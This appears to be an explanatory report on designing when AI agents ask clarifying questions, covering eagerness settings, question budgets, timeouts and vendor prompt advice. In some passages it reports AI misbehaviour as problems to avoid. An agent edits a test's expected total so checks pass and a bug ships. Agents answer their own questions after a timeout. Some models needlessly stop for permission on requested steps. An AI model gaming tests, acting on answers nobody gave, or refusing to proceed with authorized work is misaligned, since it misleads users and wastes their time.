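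Late answers also waste work. On TheAgentCompany, the share of the agent's earlier actions that never appeared in the complete run rose from 0 percent when the answer came 10 percent of the way through the task to 21.7 percent when it came 90 percent of the way through. This share is an upper limit on wasted work, since some of those actions were searches that gave the agent useful information.

### When agents ask, and what they cannot ask at the start

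In a further 300 office sessions, Gulati and colleagues let the agents decide when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The MCP-Atlas results suggest that these questions came too late to settle the goal. However, the percentages can mislead when a run is short, because a question asked as the second of four actions counts as halfway.

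Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, got better results from coding agents by separating the job of noticing gaps from the job of writing code. One agent watched the work for missing information while another did the programming. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this pair solved 69.4 percent of the incomplete tasks, compared with 61.2 percent for a single agent that did both jobs. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a summary of the study, reports when the questions came:

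- A basic interactive agent asked 97.6 percent of its questions early.
- The single agent asked 43.9 percent of its questions late.
- The pair asked 41.8 percent early and 43.4 percent in the middle.

The pair's better results may come from noticing more gaps as well as from better timing. The pair was also selective, asking nothing on 31 percent of tasks. It solved 76.9 percent of those, almost the same as an agent that couldn't ask (77.6 percent), so staying silent did little harm. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the pair solved the same share of tasks, 69.4 percent, but it asked questions on more of them and averaged 8.7 questions per task instead of 3.1.

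Asking everything before starting works fairly well when the user has a settled goal. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from paid software jobs and let agents question a simulated client only before writing any code. GPT-5.6 Luna delivered 6 percent of the projects without asking questions, 49 percent after asking them and 75 percent when given the complete requirements. In the real client conversations from which the tasks were built, an average of 69 percent of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation.

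Some requirements don't exist at the start of a task. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) found that 33 of 40 follow-up sessions on coding projects substantially added to or changed the requirements. Vijayvargiya and colleagues likewise noted in *Ambig-SWE* that real tasks often have several connected gaps that emerge during the work.

Late requirements cause rework, though perhaps less than people fear. *The 2× Rework Tax* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,553 real coding sessions. After a late requirement, agents deleted or replaced an average of 57.5 lines in their next five edits, compared with 29.4 after similar edits with no late requirement. The method overcounts deleted lines, so the ratio is more reliable than the totals. In a controlled test, withholding a constraint until the second round caused about nine extra lines of rework in that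 round, but lowered final correctness only from 95.0 to 92.9 percent. About 82 percent of the late requirements were preferences, and only 16 percent were reactions to the agent's work. An early question might have brought out many of these preferences, although some users probably didn't have them yet.

### A procedure for choosing questions

When an agent notices gaps in a request, it can go through these steps:

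1. **Look up what it can.** The agent reads the files, rules and tool definitions without changing anything. This uses up part of the early window, but reading rarely commits the agent to a wrong goal.
2. **Drop questions that can't change the next steps.** If the agent would do the same thing after any plausible answer, it doesn't ask.
3. **Group the remaining questions.** They go in one message unless the answer to one would decide whether another is needed. The agent also leaves out anything the user is unlikely to know.
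4. **Offer concrete options and recommend one.** The message says what each option would do and leaves room for an answer that isn't on the list.
5. **Ask before the first action that depends on the answer.** Questions about the goal therefore usually come first. The agent can carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer, in line with OpenAI's advice to finish authorized work before asking.

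*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated the filtering for programming tasks. A model lists possible questions with two plausible answers each, and discards a question if it can quote a part of the request that settles it. It then writes three programs for each answer to a remaining question and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups of programs reliably produce different results. Across four models, 45 percent of the questions *CONTRA* asked matched questions labeled necessary in the benchmark, and it found 38 percent of the necessary questions. The method from *Ask or Assume?* scored 33 and 24 percent on the same test.

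With GPT-5-mini, 36 percent of the agent's questions were necessary when it used both filters. That fell to 26 percent without the check for questions already answered, and to 28 percent without the program comparison. But the comparison also discarded some good questions, and without it the agent found 39 percent of the necessary questions instead of 35 percent.

These results also show a drawback of grouping questions. *CONTRA* asks one question at a time and reconsiders its list after each answer. Across the four models, 22 percent of the questions on the filtered list were necessary, compared with 45 percent of those it asked. Part of the improvement comes from a limit of five questions, but Fang and colleagues also designed the reconsideration step to drop questions that earlier answers had made unnecessary. An agent that sends the whole list at once can't drop questions this way, so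 agents should group only questions that are independent of each other.

An example in *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents, shows why concrete options help. A user asks for a program to "organize" a list. One model asks whether this means sorting and, if so, in ascending or descending order. Another asks about the structure of the items, then about their ID numbers, and takes three turns to reach the sorting order. Recommending an option saves the user more effort, but a busy user may accept it without reading. The message should therefore state the consequences next to each option.

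### Three interruptions in one message

Suppose an agent is told to "archive the old reports" and asks a question whenever it gets stuck. First it asks what "old" means. Then the archiving tool needs a destination, so the agent asks whether to use the archive folder or the permanent records store. Later it finds that this year's budget links to two of the reports, and asks whether to move those two as well. It is also unsure what to call the new folder and whether to keep the file names.

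If the agent reads before it asks, last year's archive shows how to name the folder. The tool never renames files, so an answer about file names couldn't change anything. The tool's definition reveals the choice of destination, and a search for links finds the two reports, both of which are old in either sense. Three questions are left, and each one matters whatever the answers to the others, so the agent can send them together:

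> I have three questions before I move anything.
>
> 1. Which reports count as old? **(a)** The 12 from before this year (recommended), though 7 of them have no newer version. **(b)** The 9 that have a newer version.
> 2. Where should they go? **(a)** The archive folder, where anyone can move them back (recommended). **(b)** The records store, which is permanent.
> 3. What should I do with the 2 that this year's budget links to? **(a)** Leave them in place (recommended). **(b)** Move them and break the links.
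>
> You can reply "yes" to accept my recommendations, reply with something like "1b", or give me a different rule. If I don't hear from you by 5 p.m., I'll move only the 3 reports that fit both definitions of old and aren't linked from the budget, and I'll put them in the archive folder.

The plan for no reply is more cautious than the recommendations, because silence doesn't mean that the user agrees.

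Suppose each interruption takes the user 40 seconds and answering each question takes another 20. Three questions sent separately take three minutes, while the same three in one message take one minute and 40 seconds. If the user needs ten minutes to notice each message, grouping the questions also cuts the waiting time from 30 minutes to 10.

Grouping questions also changes the threshold for asking. Suppose a wrong guess on any of the three takes four minutes to fix, and the agent is 85 percent sure of each. Guessing wastes an average of 0.6 minutes per question, while a separate question takes a full minute, so none is worth asking alone. Guessing on all three wastes an average of 1.8 minutes, while one message with all three questions takes 1.67, so asking is slightly better. Once the agent has reason to send a message, each added question takes only 20 seconds, so it is worth including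 if the agent is less than about 92 percent sure of the answer, compared with 75 percent for a question sent alone. A developer should also limit the number of questions in a message, because this calculation can justify a long list, but people skim long lists and later questions tend to be worse.

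## Decide what each level of the eagerness setting changes

A menu that offers low, medium and high eagerness has no effect until the developer decides what each level changes. Each level could set a confidence cut-off, a maximum number of questions, how disruptive a question is assumed to be, or a list of decisions the agent may make alone. Any of these can make the agent ask less, but they remove different questions.

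Suppose the agent is again 70 percent confident that "old" means "from before this year". The table shows what it would do at high eagerness under each design, using a plausible value for that level.

| What the level changes | Value at high eagerness | Wrong archive is easy to correct | Wrong archive is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence cut-off | 50% | Archives | Archives |
| Budget of questions | One per task | Asks, if it has a question left | Asks, if it has a question left |
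| Assumed cost of a question | 8 | Archives | Asks |
| Matters the agent may decide alone | Which files to move, if anyone can move them back | Archives | Asks |

### Confidence cut-offs

The eagerness setting can directly change the confidence cut-off for asking, perhaps from 90 percent at low eagerness to 75 at medium and 50 at high. This is easy to build because the agent needs only one number and nobody has to estimate the harm from an error. But no single cut-off suits both archives, because the agent is 70 percent confident in each case. A developer can set separate cut-offs for permanent and reversible actions, but many errors fall in between, and each degree of harm would need its own cut-off at every eagerness level.

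Evenly spaced cut-offs may not give evenly spaced behaviour either. On shopping tasks, Matsnev's agents chose when to ask about equally well with request-uncertainty cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.5 (F1 scores of 0.464 and 0.455, averaged over five models), but much worse at 0.75 (0.291). On household tasks, the scores were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.50. A menu with these three values would offer two levels of similar quality and one that is noticeably worse.

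### Budgets of questions

A budget limits how many questions the agent may ask during a task. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested budgets of one to three questions with eight models on 382 customer-service and shopping tasks. The simulated customers stated a general goal and gave details only when asked. Exchanges that company policy required, such as identity checks, did not count towards the budget. Without a limit, agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session.

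The researchers also scored how much attention each question demanded of the user. Every question got 1 point, plus up to 1 more if it was hard to read and up to 1 more if a judge model rated it not worth asking. Two professional annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, and in 75 percent of the judgments that weren't ties, they found the conversation with the higher attention score more tiring.

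| Condition | Attention cost saved | Reward lost, out of 49.4 points | Share of the gain from asking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 question | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| At most 2 questions | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| At most 3 questions | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |
| Instruction to ask sparingly | 16% | 2.4 | about 83% |

Agents with budgets kept 86 to 94 percent of their total reward, but that figure understates what a budget gives up, because agents that could ask nothing still earned about 35 of the 49 points. The last column is a fairer measure. Still, the budget of three lost only slightly more reward than the instruction to ask sparingly, and it saved more than twice as much attention.

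The main advantage of a budget is that a user who chooses "at most one question" gets at most one, however badly the agent estimates its own confidence. The drawback is that the limit applies no matter what the question is about. An agent might use its only question on the folder name and then discover that the archive is permanent.

The best budget also depends on the model. On telecom tasks with no limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When Zhang and colleagues valued a unit of attention at three reward points, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with budgets of two or three, and the other five did best with a budget of one. So a model that asks good questions should get a larger budget. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), a test of research agents, a GPT model gained the most from one or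 two questions and Baidu's ERNIE gained the most from three, so the choice of model may also depend on the budget.

Budgets work less well on tasks with many missing details. In a separate test, the simulated user held between 2 and 20 clues to a research question and revealed one per answer. Budgets of one to eight questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by only 15.6 percent and lost 3.1 points, so they were not worthwhile at the same exchange rate. A tight limit can also make agents take more steps. In tests by Deng and colleagues, agents took 26.5 steps per task with a limit of 6 questions and 23.6 with a limit of 16, but even higher limits raised the number to 25.1.

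Finally, the setting has to define what counts as one question. Zhang and colleagues counted messages, so three questions in one message counted as one toward the limit. That rewards grouping related questions, but a user who chose "one question" and received a ten-part form would think the setting had failed. It is better to limit interruptions and questions per message separately.

### The assumed cost of a question

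With this design, the agent estimates the value of an answer and asks a question when that value exceeds the cost assigned to the level. An answer is worth more when more is at stake, so at the same cost setting the agent needs high confidence to delete something permanently without asking, but little to name a folder. The cost is also the number users are best placed to set, because it describes their own time and patience.

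The full calculation requires probabilities and an estimate of the harm from an error, and both can be badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues tried an agent that weighed each question's estimated benefit against a cost, and its attention cost was about 4 percent higher than with no restriction. Their version measured benefit as information gain, which leaves out the stakes, so the result is better evidence against that shortcut than against the full calculation. But the full calculation has had similar trouble. When Dong and colleagues raised the cost fivefold, GPT-4.1 asked almost as many questions about animals as before. Developers can't rely on a cost in the formula to reduce questions unless they check that the model responds to it or train it to do so.

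### Lists of matters the agent may decide alone

The most predictable design is a list of the decisions the agent may make at each level. At low eagerness, the agent might choose only file and folder names. At medium, it could also choose between destinations from which anyone can retrieve files, and at high, it could choose which files to move there. Users and operators can read the list and object to an entry, and the agent doesn't need to estimate probabilities. OpenClaw's *Ask user* documentation similarly reserves the agent's question tool for decisions that belong to the user. The agent is not supposed to ask for routine confirmations or for facts it can work out itself.

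*Let a Codex skill raise a modal*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a case that a list of rules would handle well. A user tells a coding agent to get the tests passing. One test expects an order total of $42, but the code now produces $46.20, and nothing in the code shows which is right. The agent edits the test, all the checks pass, and the bug reaches customers. An agent might be confident enough in that edit to pass a confidence cut-off, but a rule against changing a test's expected result without asking would still require it to ask first.

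Nobody can list in advance every decision that should require a question, and the agent still has to recognise when a decision is on the list. A list also doesn't account for how sure the agent is. If "which files to move" is on it, the agent asks even when a written rule leaves it 99 percent sure of the answer.

These designs combine well. The assumed penalty for asking can vary by level, a short list can hold the exceptions that stay the same at every level, and a generous limit on questions can stop an agent that keeps asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used a similar combination in their question-answering tests, which penalized long messages and allowed at most ten clarifying questions per conversation.

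### Three levels worked through

In the 70/30 example, an answer is worth 1.5 if a wrong archive is easy to correct (a loss of 5) and 9 if it is permanent (a loss of 30). Suppose the developer sets the cost of a question at 0.5 for low eagerness, 2 for medium and 8 for high. The agent asks if the answer is worth more than the question costs. The table also gives the equivalent asking thresholds from the two-cost rule, using the same losses.

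| Eagerness | Cost of a question | Easy to correct | Threshold | Permanent | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, asks | 90% | 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, asks | 98% |
| Medium | 2 | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, archives | 60% | 9 − 2 = 7, asks | 93% |
| High | 8 | 1.5 − 8 = −6.5, archives | 0% | 9 − 8 = 1, asks | 73% |
| Above high | 12 | 1.5 − 12 = −10.5, archives | 0% | 9 − 12 = −3, archives | 60% |

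The agent asks a question at all three eagerness levels when a wrong archive would be permanent, but only at the low level when it would be easy to correct. Raising the eagerness setting should remove the less important questions first.

The last row shows the effect of adding a "very high" level with a cost of 12. The agent now sends twelve files to permanent storage despite a 30 percent chance that it misunderstood the request. This would be the right choice if an interruption were that bad. But a user who picks the top level is probably tired of questions about folder names and never meant to rate an interruption as worse than losing a colleague's report.

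Even with the top level left out, a slightly overconfident agent can skip questions it should ask. The threshold at high eagerness is 73 percent, so an agent that reports 75 percent confidence but is right only 70 percent of the time won't ask.

One remedy is to cap the penalty for asking a question before a permanent action. If the developer wants the threshold to stay at or above 90 percent, and a mistake has a loss of 30, the cap is (1 − 0.9) × 30 = 3. The high eagerness setting then uses a penalty of 8 for ordinary decisions and 3 for permanent ones, so the overconfident agent asks. The cap still depends on the agent's confidence and the estimated loss of 30, so large errors in either could make the cap fail.

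A fixed rule relies on neither. It could forbid the agent, at every level, from taking a permanent action on a file while there is real doubt about whether the user meant that file. The agent could still ask or leave the file alone. With a cost of 12, it would then leave the disputed files where they are, so the worst result is unfinished work. The rule will delay some jobs that would have gone well. It also works only if the agent can tell which actions are permanent, so the developer should label each tool in advance rather than leave the model to guess from the tool's name.

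High eagerness doesn't always require the agent to ask a question, even before a permanent archive. If the agent can archive just the five files that both readings cover, and doing so is worth 4, an answer is worth only 6. Interrupting someone counts as a loss of 8, so the agent archives the five and lists the other eleven without asking.

### What the agent does instead of asking

When the setting suppresses a question, the agent still needs a way to deal with its doubt without silently guessing. It should first check whether the user has already answered. Zhang and colleagues added a review step that compared each proposed question with a record of the user's earlier replies and the agent's findings. With the same budgets, this reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 12.7 percent, with little loss of reward. The review removed 20 percent of the questions that the judge scored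 4 or lower out of 10, but only 5 percent of those scored 8 or higher. Without the record, it removed good and bad questions alike.

On the shopping tasks, this check sometimes failed because the reviewing model treated options on a product page, such as a larger size, as if the customer had chosen them. It then blocked questions that the agent should have asked. Requiring a specific reason for each blocked question largely fixed this on the shopping tasks, but not on the retail tasks.

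If there is no earlier answer, the agent can proceed on a stated assumption when the action is easy to correct. Suppose, as before, that an unnoticed wrong archive is as bad as a permanent one. If a one-line note raises the share of errors the user catches from 50 to 90 percent, the average value of proceeding rises from 4.75 to 7.75. To have that effect, the note must be specific enough for the user to check, such as "I moved the 12 reports dated before this year, including 7 that have no newer version" rather than "I made some reasonable assumptions."

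A reversible draft is better when the final action is permanent. The agent can put the twelve files in an ordinary folder named "For the records store" and leave the transfer to the user. It can also write an email without sending it, or fill a shopping basket without paying. The user still has to finish the job, so a draft works poorly if they expected to come back to completed work.

The agent can also hold a question until the end. In the earlier example, a question took the user 60 seconds, including 40 for the interruption. If the user is going to read the final report anyway, a question there takes only about 20. This works for a self-contained part of the task, such as the two reports that this year's budget links to, which the agent can leave in place until it gets an answer. It works poorly for the goal of the whole task, because on MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 70 percent of the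 way through was no better than never learning it. Held questions should come at the top of the report, because people often stop reading once they see that the work is done.

### How products let agents ask

Current coding agents control how readily they ask questions mostly through modes and question tools. When Claude Code needs direction, it calls a tool that shows the user one to four questions, each with two to four options. In its developer guide, Anthropic recommends adding an "Other" choice for typed answers, since the options won't always cover what users want. Questions are especially common in plan mode.

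A programmer can easily turn off the question tool by accident, because an agent with a restricted list of tools can use it only if the list includes it. In Claude Code and OpenClaw, subagents, which the main agent starts to do parts of a job, don't have the tool. A subagent that finds a gap has to guess or report the gap to the main agent, and a developer should instruct it to report.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar tool that lets the agent ask one to three questions. A change in *Agent IDE*, an offshoot of Codex that carries over its change history, restricts the tool to Plan mode and adds to the default mode's instructions that the tool is unavailable there. The user who wrote the forum post about the $42 test had run into this restriction. Outside Plan mode, the agent could ask only in the ordinary chat, where a question is easy to scroll past. These modes are in effect an eagerness setting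 with two widely separated levels. However, a user who leaves Plan mode so that the agent can edit files also makes it harder for the agent to ask questions.

An agent can also time its questions to the stages of a project. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes Conductor, an extension to the company's coding agent that uses a question tool to confirm critical decisions at each milestone. The user can predict when questions will come, but the agent may have no doubts at a milestone or develop a serious one before the next.

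Deep research products ask questions at the start, when the user is probably still at the screen. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the system may ask clarifying questions and then propose a research plan, which the user can edit before the work begins. The user can also interrupt the research to change its focus or sources. The plan works as a stated assumption that the user sees before the agent acts on it. But the user can catch only the errors that show up in the plan. If the plan for the question about an inhaled drug had included "evidence on bleeding", the user might well have approved it without noticing that the agent meant bleeding in the lungs rather than the throat.

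### When nobody can answer

The question about the reports takes a minute to answer at 5:55 p.m. but delays the work overnight if the agent asks it at 6:05, after the user has left. An agent with an overnight job should therefore do its reading first and ask its questions before the user goes home, including any it would normally leave until they came up. Even a user who has set eagerness high may then prefer three questions to an unfinished job in the morning.

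Some doubts will still come up at night. The agent can continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer, but then it has to wait, stop, or proceed on a default after a time limit. Waiting doesn't have to tie up a computer. Anthropic describes how a programmer can have Claude's process exit when it needs a reply and resume later from the saved session.

When a question's time limit runs out, the agent should do whatever it would have done if it had been unable to ask, subject to the same fixed rules. The user's silence gives it no information about what they want, so if it was 70 percent confident when it asked, it is still 70 percent confident. This default can differ from the option the agent recommended. With a permanent archive, the agent should move the five files on which both readings agree (worth 4) rather than the twelve it recommended (worth 1 on average).

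Products differ in who controls the timer. Claude Code waits for the user's answer by default, but users can set a limit of 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes. According to Anthropic, when the time runs out, Claude Code continues with whatever options the user had already selected. In Codex, the model can attach a time limit to a question. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026), a guide from a company that sells tools for coding agents, describes questions that Codex answered for itself after 60 seconds. As of 31 July 2026, Codex had no setting to turn this off. An eagerness setting would mean much less here, because a model that is too ready to proceed could ask a question and then answer it itself.

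Mercer recommends instructing the model to wait for the user. Some users found that the model did not always follow this instruction, so Mercer also recommends a short script that removes the time limit before the question appears. For unattended runs, the guide suggests different defaults for different actions. An agent that is only reading takes the narrowest option and continues, but it stops and waits before deleting something, spending money, sending a message or widening the task. Because these defaults depend on the harm an error would cause, they are more useful than a single time limit for every question.

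The agent also needs to know whether a person skipped the question or the timer expired. A person who skips a question is in effect telling the agent to use its judgement, but someone who is away from the desk hasn't given any instruction. A user of the code editor Cursor filed a bug report, *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, about agents that received a message saying the user had skipped their questions when nobody had touched the dialog. The delay ranged from about 44 seconds to three hours, and the agents went ahead without answers. An application should report the two events to the agent in different words and record which one happened, so that reviewers can find the decisions the agent made after a timeout.

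### Learning preferences from the user's behaviour

Users may not want to choose a level, or may not know which one suits them until they have worked with the agent for a while. The agent could instead infer their preferences from earlier conversations. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 31 preferences about how an agent should interact. These include whether users want to confirm every action, each group of related actions, or none, and whether they want to settle every ambiguity at the start or deal with each one as it comes up.

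Each simulated user had one preference and showed it only through behaviour, for example by growing impatient when the agent asked for confirmation halfway through a job. Four models attempted 283 tasks twice, once with general instructions and once with instructions to infer the user's preferences from a sample of earlier conversation. The same four models then rated the conversations on scales from 1 to 5.

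With the history, the average score for matching the user's preferences rose from 3.28 to 3.88, or 18.5 percent, and the average for user experience rose by 7.6 percent. The gain in matching preferences ranged from 4 percent for Kimi K2 to 32 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The models also completed tasks slightly more accurately. Most models made their largest gains on preferences about transparency, such as whether to explain which tool they were using. They improved less on the group of preferences that includes how much initiative the agent should take, which is closer to what an eagerness setting controls.

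The experiment probably overstates what the history itself contributed. Unlike the general instructions, the instructions that came with the history also encouraged agents to call several tools per turn and warned of a penalty for needlessly using the tools for explaining actions or asking for confirmation. The experiment also had only about nine tasks per preference. Five volunteers rated 20 of the conversations, and their ratings agreed moderately to strongly with the judges'.

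The most useful part of *PrefIx* for an eagerness setting may be its separate categories. A user who wants no confirmations may still want the agent to settle ambiguities at the start, so a single slider for both would serve that user badly. Inferring the level from a user's history also carries a risk that a menu doesn't. An agent that sees a user dismiss ten questions about folder names might conclude that the user dislikes all questions, and stop asking about permanent moves. A cautious product would use the history only to suggest a level to the user, and wouldn't let it change the fixed rules.

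### When the operator and the user want different levels

A company that deploys a shopping agent may want few questions so that customers complete their purchases, while a customer may want the agent to check before it buys anything. The two-cost rule suggests that the user's setting should change the cost of a question, because the user answers the questions and is the best judge of that cost. Errors often harm other people, such as the colleagues who still need the archived reports, so the operator should set the cost of those errors, along with the fixed rules. When an error harms the user, as with an unwanted purchase, the user should be able to raise the cost assigned to it too.

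Published rules about whose setting prevails mostly cover permission requests and how much a model reasons, but similar rules could apply to clarifying questions. In Claude Code, an organisation's settings override everyone else's, and a project's settings normally override an individual user's. If eagerness worked that way, the owner of a shared project could decide how often the agent interrupts everyone who works on it. Claude Code avoids this for the time limit on questions by using the limit in the user's own settings and ignoring any limit in the project's settings.

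For some other settings, the stricter value takes precedence. Anthropic's *settings reference* explains that if several people cap how much reasoning the model may do, the lowest cap applies, so nobody can raise a limit that someone else has set. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* documentation shows that administrators can list the approval policies they allow in Codex, and users must choose from that list.

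The operator could reasonably set a range of eagerness levels and let the user choose one within it. Either of them could add to the list of matters that always require a question, but neither could remove the other's entries. Claude Code has a comparable list of actions that normally prompt the user for permission, even in modes that would otherwise approve them. But an organisation can make its own rules the only saved ones. Claude Code then ignores a user's saved request for more prompts, although it keeps rules the user sets for the current session. An operator might want that control to keep behaviour uniform, but it is harder to justify for clarifying questions, where the user is asking the agent to check what the user wants.

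This arrangement leads to more questions. If the operator requires three and the user adds another three, the agent may ask six, which neither of them would have chosen. Questions the operator requires should be excluded from the user's budget, as they were in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Otherwise, three compulsory confirmations would use up a budget of three before the agent could ask about anything else. The product then has to tell the user which questions are compulsory. It should also show the level in force. If a user picks high eagerness and the operator's range stops at medium, the menu should display "medium, set by your organisation", or the user will reasonably conclude that the setting is broken.

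## State the setting in the prompt and check that the model responds

The easiest way to set an eagerness level is to write it into the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The developer writes one passage for each level, and the menu choice determines which passage the prompt includes. This requires no training, but the model may ignore the passage, overreact to it or apply it to the wrong questions. In the tests described earlier, a short note changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, but encouragement to ask made Llama 3.1 70B ask more needless questions and had no effect on Qwen 3 Coder.

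### From a ban on questions to a rule for asking

OpenAI has changed its advice on clarifying questions as its models have changed. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding* suggested the blanket instruction "Do not ask the human to confirm or clarify assumptions". The instruction told the model to choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and document it for the user afterwards, on the grounds that it could always adjust later. The model cannot adjust later after a permanent archive, but the instruction in effect sets the asking threshold to zero for every action.

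OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.5 recommends keeping words such as "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules without exceptions, and using decision rules for matters of judgement, including when to ask. Under its sample prompt, the model should work from context and reasonable assumptions, and ask a narrow question only when the missing information "would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk".

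This rule is close to the value of information, since it excludes questions that can't change the result. But it allows a question whose answer would change the result even when a wrong result takes only a minute to fix. The rule also contains no number, so whether archiving twelve files instead of nine is a "material" difference depends on how the model interprets the word. A developer has to test the rule to find the threshold, and has nothing obvious to change between eagerness levels.

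GPT-6 Astra needs the opposite correction from a model that guesses too much. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, it is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification where they would have made an assumption. OpenAI warns that it may therefore stop when the user expects it to carry on, and offers three passages to make it ask less:

- The model should infer the user's intent from the instructions and the conversation, "bias towards action", and keep going until the task is complete, except where a step is clearly destructive or irreversible.
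- It should treat phrases such as "can you" and "help me" as instructions to do the work, and not reply with a plan or an offer.
- Before it asks a clarifying question, it should finish the work the user has already authorized, so that the user has something concrete to review.

The table shows what an agent would do if it followed each piece of advice exactly and was 70 percent sure that "old" means "from before this year".

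| Advice for | Wrong archive is easy to correct | Wrong archive is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Archives, then reports its assumption | Archives, then reports its assumption |
| GPT-5.5 | Depends on what the model counts as material | Asks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Archives | Asks |

The last row matches the medium level in the three-level menu above, but the third passage for GPT-6 Astra combines clarifying questions with requests for approval, which need different timing. An agent should finish a page before it requests approval to publish it, but it should ask about an unclear goal before it builds anything, because answers about the goal can quickly lose their value. A developer who uses this passage should limit it to approvals and to questions that don't affect work already under way.

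Suppressing any of this model's questions is also risky, because the few it asked in the telecom tests by Zhang and colleagues greatly improved its results. By default, it also asks some questions without stopping work. The user has to read these, but they don't delay the task, so a developer should count them separately from questions that block it.

### Other instructions that affect questions

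Other instructions in the model's context can conflict with the passage for the chosen level. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive than earlier models to project files and "skills" (files of instructions for a particular kind of work), and that unclear or conflicting guidance in them can make it pause early. A user might choose high eagerness and still get constant questions because a project file written for an older model contains the instruction "confirm every step".

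OpenAI suggests instructing the model to put the user's instructions ahead of a skill's, and to name the file and quote the line whenever a skill makes it pause. The model's explanation may be wrong, so deleting the line and rerunning the task helps check whether that line caused the pause. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI recommended telling the model which important ambiguities should trigger a question, and stating each rule only once, because repeating "ask first" can produce needless requests for approval.

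### When an instruction about permission suppresses questions

Anthropic's advice for its recent models addresses a different problem. Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes stops to ask permission for a step the user has already requested ("Shall I apply this?"), and *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* offers two passages to prevent this.

The first passage tells the model that the user "is not watching in real time and cannot answer questions mid-task". It instructs the model to carry out reversible actions that follow from the request, and to stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. Anthropic attributes much of the effect to the statement that nobody is watching. It also warns that the passage can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. A developer who adds the passage to reduce permission requests can therefore unintentionally reduce clarifying questions too.

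The second passage deals with ambiguity directly. The model makes routine judgement calls itself and should "check in only when different readings would lead to materially different work". If a question comes up partway through, the model first does everything that doesn't depend on the answer. It then states the assumption it made, unless a wrong guess would be unsafe or make the work useless. In that case, it delivers its progress so far and ends the message with the question.

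Anthropic recommends using both passages, or only the first if space is short, because the first is mostly responsible for keeping the model going. For an eagerness setting, the second is more important to keep, because the first covers ambiguity only in a brief exception for information that nobody but the user can provide.

The statement that the user isn't watching should also be true. If the user is at the keyboard, the model has no reason to hold back its questions. A product could choose the sentence automatically, based on whether the user has been active in the last few minutes.

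For the earlier Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* has a shorter rule. The model should pause only for a destructive or irreversible action, a real change of scope, or "input that only they can provide". Anthropic found no need to list every case. The last condition sensibly rules out questions the agent could answer by looking, but it still allows questions whose answers matter little, such as what the user wants to name the archive folder.

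Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers all the company's current models, contains two passages that look like the ends of an eagerness setting. Under the first, the model acts by default. If the user's intent is unclear, it infers the most useful likely action and uses its tools to find missing details. Under the second, it responds to ambiguity with information, research and recommendations, and changes nothing until the user explicitly asks. Neither passage mentions asking a question. An agent given the second passage would probably list the old reports under both definitions, recommend one, and leave all forty where they are. This is safe, but a developer who wants a less eager agent to ask more questions has to say so in the prompt.

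Suppressing too many questions may do more harm as models improve. According to Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5*, the user's ability to clarify unknowns now limits the quality of work with that model, and some unknowns appear only deep in the implementation.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that moving from Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, is mostly a matter of changing the model's name. None of the behaviour changes it lists concerns questions, but one is a good reason to test old instructions again. Developers can usually get Fable 5.1 to skip its reasoning by telling it to reply straight away. When Anthropic tried this with Fable 5.2, the model still reasoned first at medium effort and higher. An instruction about questions could stop working in the same way.

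### Models start from different thresholds

Neither company gives figures for how many questions these instructions add or remove. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how language models choose between acting on their own prediction and handing the decision to a person, and whether stating the costs improves that choice. A handover differs from a clarifying question because the person makes the whole decision instead of supplying a missing detail. But the threshold works in the same direction, and a higher one means more handovers.

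The researchers used five datasets of recorded human decisions, and the models had to predict:

- whether a guest would keep or cancel a hotel booking
- whether a lender would approve a loan
- whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic
- which of two films a viewer would rate higher
- which group of people a driver would want a self-driving car to save in an unavoidable accident

The main results come from the first four, and the accident dilemmas served as a side check.

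In each trial, the model first read a case with a hint of known accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700, and made a prediction. In a second step, it saw that prediction and chose whether to act on it or hand over the decision. Because the hint supplied the accuracy, the choice mainly reflected how cautious the model was, not how well it judged its own ability.

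The researchers repeated this with hints of different accuracy, usually on 250 cases per condition, and fitted a straight line to the handover rates. A model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which the line predicts a 50% handover rate.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54–56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
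| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% |
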